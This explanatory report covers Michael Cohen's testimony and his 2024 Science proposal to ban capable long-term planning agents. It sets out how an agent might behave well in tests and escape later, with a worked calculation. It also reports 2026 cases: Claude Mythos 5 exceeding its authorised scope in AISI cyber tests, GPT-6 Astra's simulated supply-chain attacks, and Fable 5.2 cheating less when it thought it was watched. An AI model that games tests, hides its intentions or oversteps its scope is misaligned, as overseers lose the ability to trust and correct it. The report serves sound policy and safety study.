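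Bell then turned to Osborne, who found some hope in the world's record of regulating the use of nuclear weapons. If everyone came to see advanced AI as comparably dangerous, Osborne said, perhaps countries could agree on similar frameworks. He introduced this condition with "as Mr Cohen said", which may have caused some of the later confusion. Gizmodo's *British doctoral student tells Parliament* attributed the call for nuclear-style regulation to Cohen, and The Independent attributed it to the Oxford researchers jointly. Computer Weekly's *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom* correctly attributed the comparison to Osborne.

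Cohen had spoken of a shared understanding of the risks, but he had not compared AI to nuclear weapons. The comparison made it sound as if he wanted tight regulation of the whole technology, when he wanted to restrict one class of algorithms and leave most of AI alone.

### His forecasts

Cohen told the MPs that he had "no idea" when superhuman AI would come, though he expected investment to continue until it did. He thought governments should prepare for it to come early, because if it did and they weren't ready, they would be out of luck. When Bell pressed him for a forecast, he recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the prospect of nuclear energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. He then made several predictions.

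| Cohen's forecast, January 2023 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| "I think we have several years at least" | Correct so far, after nearly four years |
| A small chance of "something like this" within five years | Open until 25 January 2028 |
| A chance that it will not come for another 60 years | Open, possibly until 2083 |
| The world might look much as it does today only months before | Nobody can judge this until it arrives |

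By "something like this," Cohen could have meant superhuman AI or the takeover he feared, but neither has happened. His five-year forecast will be hard to score even in January 2028, because he gave no number. If superhuman AI has not arrived by then, that would fit a 1% chance about as well as a 10% chance. An earlier arrival would count against him only in the sense that he had called it unlikely.

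The Remote Labor Index, one measure of how far AI still has to go, gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients paid for and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, so the best agent still falls short on most projects. Cohen's definition also sets a higher bar, because the index counts a tie with the professional as a success and covers only remote work.

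The index is also relevant to what Cohen said when Metcalfe observed that AI was helping workers rather than replacing them. Cohen said that AI could not yet do what people do, and that he did not expect to see much "gradual encroachment". He pointed to horses, whose work the combustion engine simply took over. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is abrupt, but Anthropic's table also gives about 21% for two other recent models, so agents have passed through a stage at which they could do some of this work but not most of it. The index measures what agents can do, not how many people have lost work to them, so it cannot settle whether replacement will be gradual.

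### The committee's response

By August 2023, the MPs' committee had become the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Its interim report that month, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, quoted the remark about the Mars button. The MPs added that reaching a shared understanding of the risks, with inspections like those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, would be a significant diplomatic and technical challenge. They also rejected the view of AI as something that creates "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". Cohen's argument assumes that AI systems can make their own decisions, but not that they are sentient.

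The interim report urged the government to introduce a "tightly-focussed AI Bill". The bill would at least have required existing regulators to give due regard to the government's principles for AI, such as safety and fairness. The government had set out these principles in a March 2023 white paper, where it chose to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach close to Osborne's advice and far from Cohen's.

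In its final report of May 2024, the committee did not take up Cohen's proposal. None of its responses to the twelve challenges it identified would restrict a class of algorithms. It accepted the government's assessment that existential risks were "high impact but low probability", and wanted regulators to concentrate on present harms. It gave the main responsibility for existential risk to the national security services, with support from the AI Safety Institute. The MPs were also unconvinced that a global regime for governing AI was realistic or desirable.

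They did tell the next government to be ready to legislate if existing powers and developers' voluntary commitments were not enough. They asked ministers to say what would trigger a new law, and suggested basing the trigger on a model's performance or the computing power used to train it. Either trigger could apply to a very capable predictor that Cohen would not have regulated.

The committee agreed with Cohen that some models would remain black boxes but, unlike him, recommended that regulators prioritize testing what the models produce. In the press release *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, committee chair Greg Clark gave the example of biases that nobody can detect in a model's construction. Tests can find such biases because a biased model has no reason to hide them, but Cohen worried about a system that would behave well until it could no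 longer be stopped.

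## The 2024 proposal in Science to ban the most capable planning agents

Fourteen months after the hearing, Cohen made his case for regulation in *Science*, which published the three-page article *Regulating advanced artificial agents* on 5 April 2024. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments forbid developers to build long-term planning agents (LTPAs) above a certain level of capability. Cohen's co-authors were the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The five did not regard the AI systems of 2024 as a threat to human existence, but they wanted a rule in place before anyone built a system that was.

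### From reward seekers to planners

A long-term planning agent (LTPA) is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy Podcast in September 2024 that reinforcement learning (RL) agents with long horizons are the central example in current research.

His 2022 argument concerned agents that take control of their reward, but an LTPA need not receive any reward. Suppose a program with no reward signal plans how to keep a river clean for fifty years, using a written definition of clean water. People might switch it off or rewrite its goal, and either would spoil the plan, so a plan that stops them from interfering rates higher. This kind of reasoning supports the claim by Cohen and colleagues that LTPAs in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control.

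The wider claim depends less on Cohen's dispute with Alex Turner, because it no longer matters whether training makes reward a system's goal. The system only has to plan far ahead toward some goal that people might interfere with. A critic could still doubt that training produces goals that stable.

Cohen said on the podcast that the wider category of LTPAs includes some possible agents that would be "not only benign but magnificent", and that disaster does not follow from the definition alone. He claims that nobody knows how to build an LTPA that could escape human control but would choose not to. He would therefore put the burden of proof on the developer.

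The definition also omits the requirement in his January 2023 proposal that the agent use a learned model of the world. Even a traditional chess program might therefore count as an LTPA, though the ban would not cover it because its abilities are narrow.

### Why testing may fail

Cohen and colleagues reject a policy of letting developers build the most capable LTPAs and test each one before release. They describe these agents as systems "that cannot be safely tested". The argument below includes the explanation Cohen gave on the podcast.

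1. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers have to give it what looks like a chance to do so.
2. If the chance is real, a capable agent may take it and succeed.
3. If the chance is fake and the agent recognises this, it has a reason to behave, because only agents that pass get released into the world.
4. A safe and informative test therefore has to fool the agent.

Cohen accepted that testers can fool some agents, but said this "might work until it doesn't". In his view, researchers could publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that the method works on the best agents of the day, without any of them explaining how to control an agent that recognises a test.

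The third step depends on how well the agent can tell a test from reality, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent sees an apparent chance to escape and assigns probability q to the chance being a test. Escaping is worth 1 to the agent if the chance is real and 0 if it is a test, because the testers would then shut the agent down. Behaving is worth 0.6 in both cases.

Trying to escape: 1 − q

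Behaving: 0.6

The agent tries to escape if q < 0.4

If tests and reality look identical to the agent, q is the same in both, so an agent with a q below 0.4 reveals itself in the first test, and one with a q above 0.4 behaves in reality too. If the agent can tell them apart, its q is near 1 in every test and near 0 at the first real chance, so it passes all the tests and then escapes.

Testers can make ordinary use resemble a test, for instance by planting fake chances to escape in an agent's daily work. This would deter an agent that couldn't spot the fakes. But an agent capable enough to escape would presumably also be good at spotting them, and it could wait until it was sure a chance was real.

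### What tests found in 2026

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) learned how risky it can be to test an agent with real access to the world. AISI (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for the most serious case. No real-world harm followed. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off.

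The test did catch serious misconduct, which counts against any claim that testing is useless for today's agents. Mythos 5 also did not behave like the agent in Cohen's third step. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It treated this belief as permission to misbehave, whereas a cunning agent that believed it was in a test would have behaved well. Mythos 5 also often went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

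Fooling a model also still worked in September. AISI used language models to simulate an entire test for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so nothing the model did could affect the real world. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke the rules more often than the earlier models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

Results from newer Claude models are closer to what Cohen predicted. In replays of the July test, these models misbehaved less but said more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If two organisations with such close access to the models cannot settle this, good behaviour in a test is already hard to interpret.

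*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gives similar evidence. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempted it to, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used one sentence in one environment. Fable 5.2 may also have taken the sentence as a hint to behave well, rather than trying to deceive the testers.

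Anthropic has looked for signs that its models recognise tests, both in their internal processing and in what they write. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated judge found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

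In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They called their review relatively lightweight, and it relied only on Anthropic's internal report. If limited ability is the main source of safety, that safety will shrink as models improve, whether or not they pass their tests.

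All these agents are much weaker than those the *Science* article would ban, so their behaviour cannot show how an agent able to take over would act. The results do show that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. Cohen's argument also requires an agent to behave well in order to get a later chance to escape, and none of the results establishes that.

### What the law would forbid

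The article's core proposal includes a ban on the most capable long-term planning agents (LTPAs) and strict controls on the resources needed to build them. Cohen and colleagues also propose production controls and mandatory reporting, so that regulators know who is making what. On the podcast, Cohen described how lawmakers could define which agents to ban.

1. They write the definition of an LTPA into law.
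2. They list the capabilities that would let an agent escape human control and take over infrastructure.
3. They estimate what resources and what kind of training could produce an agent with those capabilities.
4. They forbid any LTPA above that level, whether or not it has yet shown the capabilities.

The estimate in the third step takes the place of a test. Cohen suggested measuring computing power, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. He called this measure crude and did not commit to a number, speaking first of "10 to the 20 something" and then of perhaps "10 to the 30 something". *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) estimates that Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A limit of 10³⁰ would allow 25,000 times as much. If the limit were 10²⁵, it would already have ruled out any LTPA trained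 on Llama's scale. The article leaves the number to regulators, whose choice would therefore determine whether the ban halts development immediately or is a precaution for the distant future.

Cohen said the rules should loosen as the science of safety improves, and should eventually allow long-term planning agents that people can be confident are safe. His own pessimistic agents are early attempts at such designs. But in 2024 he saw no roadmap to a solution, and said governments could not wait for one before regulating.

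For other countries, he suggested treaties with checks on compliance, or restrictions on access to the necessary resources. He conceded that a law strong enough to solve the problem might not be politically feasible. In the meantime, he thought export controls on hardware and more openness about companies' safety tests could help.

### Harmless systems and hybrid models

The podcast's host asked how lawmakers could avoid harming useful systems. Cohen answered that the ban would certainly catch some harmless ones, because nobody can yet say exactly which agents would escape if given the chance. He would exempt pure imitations of people and systems trained with too little computing power to be dangerous. He thought research could narrow the ban further, but doubted it would ever closely match the set of dangerous agents.

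Such mistakes do more harm as agents become more useful. AISI notes that people increasingly use models to carry out long tasks without supervision, and an agent that does this well is close to the definition of an LTPA. Whether the ban would do much harm in practice again depends on the threshold.

Language models are especially hard to classify. Cohen called them an "unholy hybrid" of imitation and RL. He said they were technically reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", since most of their ability came from imitation. That description was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now, because developers have since used RL far more heavily to train models that reason at length and act as agents.

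Cohen also acknowledged that a system may need more than human intelligence to predict exactly what a person would write, even though the text it produces is only as clever as the person. Retraining it towards another goal might let it use that extra intelligence. This makes his exemption for imitators harder to police, because a developer could legally build a huge imitator and then turn it into a forbidden planner with comparatively little extra training. A threshold that counted all the computing power used since the start would cover the retrained system, but regulators would still have to learn of the retraining.

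### Computing power after training

Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM, finds the case against building long-term planning agents compelling but objects to judging them by training compute. Much of a modern agent's reasoning ability comes from computation at run time, when it searches through possible plans before acting. Two agents trained with the same amount of compute may therefore differ greatly in ability.

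Cohen's podcast remarks partly answer this objection, because he also spoke of forbidding people to run planning algorithms with too much computing power. But Osogami argues that run-time compute is a poor measure too. Many people can run copies of an agent in parallel, and an agent can store the results of one run for use in another. It can also learn from its own searches and then reach the same answers with much less computation.

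Cohen would instead limit how many actions an agent may take before a person has to step in. Regulators would allow sequences of T actions once they had enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carried very low risk. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, a limit on sequence length, and evidence that shorter sequences were safe.

This replaces an estimate of capability with something a regulator can count. However, it relies on the kind of evidence Cohen distrusts. An agent that needed 1,000 steps to escape might behave perfectly for the first 999, and Osogami himself warns that agents could act harmlessly until after their release. A limit on actions also doesn't shorten the agent's planning horizon, because the agent could pursue one plan across many approved sequences as long as each looked innocent to the person checking it.

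### Measuring agency instead

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would have regulators measure how much agency a system has, separately from its intelligence. They propose three dimensions:

- how rigidly the system keeps the same preferences across tasks,
- how far it proceeds without asking people, and
- how persistently it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail.

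Their method measures a model's internal activity rather than its answers. Researchers would train a probe, a simple statistical test, to recognise the pattern of activity for each dimension. They could then strengthen or weaken that pattern while the model runs. Regulators could set stricter limits on agency for sensitive uses, let insurers charge more for systems with high agency, and ban systems above a fixed level.

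Such a law could permit a very intelligent system with little agency, which a threshold based on computing power might restrict. It might also avoid part of the testing problem, because a model's internal activity may be harder to disguise than its answers. But Boddy and Joseph have not tried the method, and they acknowledge that it needs testing across different agents. The probes would also have to work on models more capable than those they were trained on. To avoid relying on this kind of inspection, Cohen had proposed rules for algorithms.

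### Acting before the evidence is in

Cohen complained on the podcast that academics rarely engaged with his argument. Some told him they did not speculate. Others said they worried more about a different problem, but did not explain why the one he raised was not a concern.

A third response is for governments to improve the evidence first. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, July 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should rest on scientific evidence and also speed up its production. The public knows about the incident at AISI because a government body tests models and publishes its findings, which illustrates the value of this approach.

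The approach is compatible with Cohen's interim measures, such as openness about safety tests, but not with his timing. He thinks the decisive evidence about a dangerous LTPA might arrive only when it escapes, in which case a government that waits for proof will act too late. But if a government accepts his reasoning without proof, it may give up large benefits to prevent something that would never have happened. The better choice depends on how likely the danger is, and the testing argument, even if sound, provides no estimate of that.

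### The ban and the law

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, took up the proposal and called for a prohibition on long-term planning agents until someone proves them safe. Lawmakers have been more cautious. The EU's AI Act also uses training compute, and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. But as Osogami explains, exceeding that threshold brings duties such as technical documentation and does not make the model illegal.

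When Cohen spoke on the podcast, California was considering SB 1047, a bill aimed at AI that caused mass casualties or at least half a billion dollars in damage. He defended it, though he said it was not really about loss of control. He argued that investors' fierce opposition made sense only if they thought such harm was possible, since without harm there would be little to pay. His argument overlooked that a company may also object to the cost of complying with a law or defending itself in court. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill later that month.

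Britain's government has come closer to Cohen's view of the danger than to his proposed ban. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways people could not be sure of controlling. He quoted a letter from AISI, which Byrne reproduces in part in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In the letter, AISI reported evidence that AI companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems.

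Burnham called for nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails that Britain will promote when it leads the G20 in 2027:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
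- Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

None of these would ban a class of algorithms, and neither the EU's AI Act nor the British plan includes the ban that Cohen and his co-authors proposed. The first and third guardrails also assume that people can detect a dangerous system. AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Those standards may or may not say what a developer must do when no available test can establish that a system is safe, the case for which the *Science* article proposed a ban.
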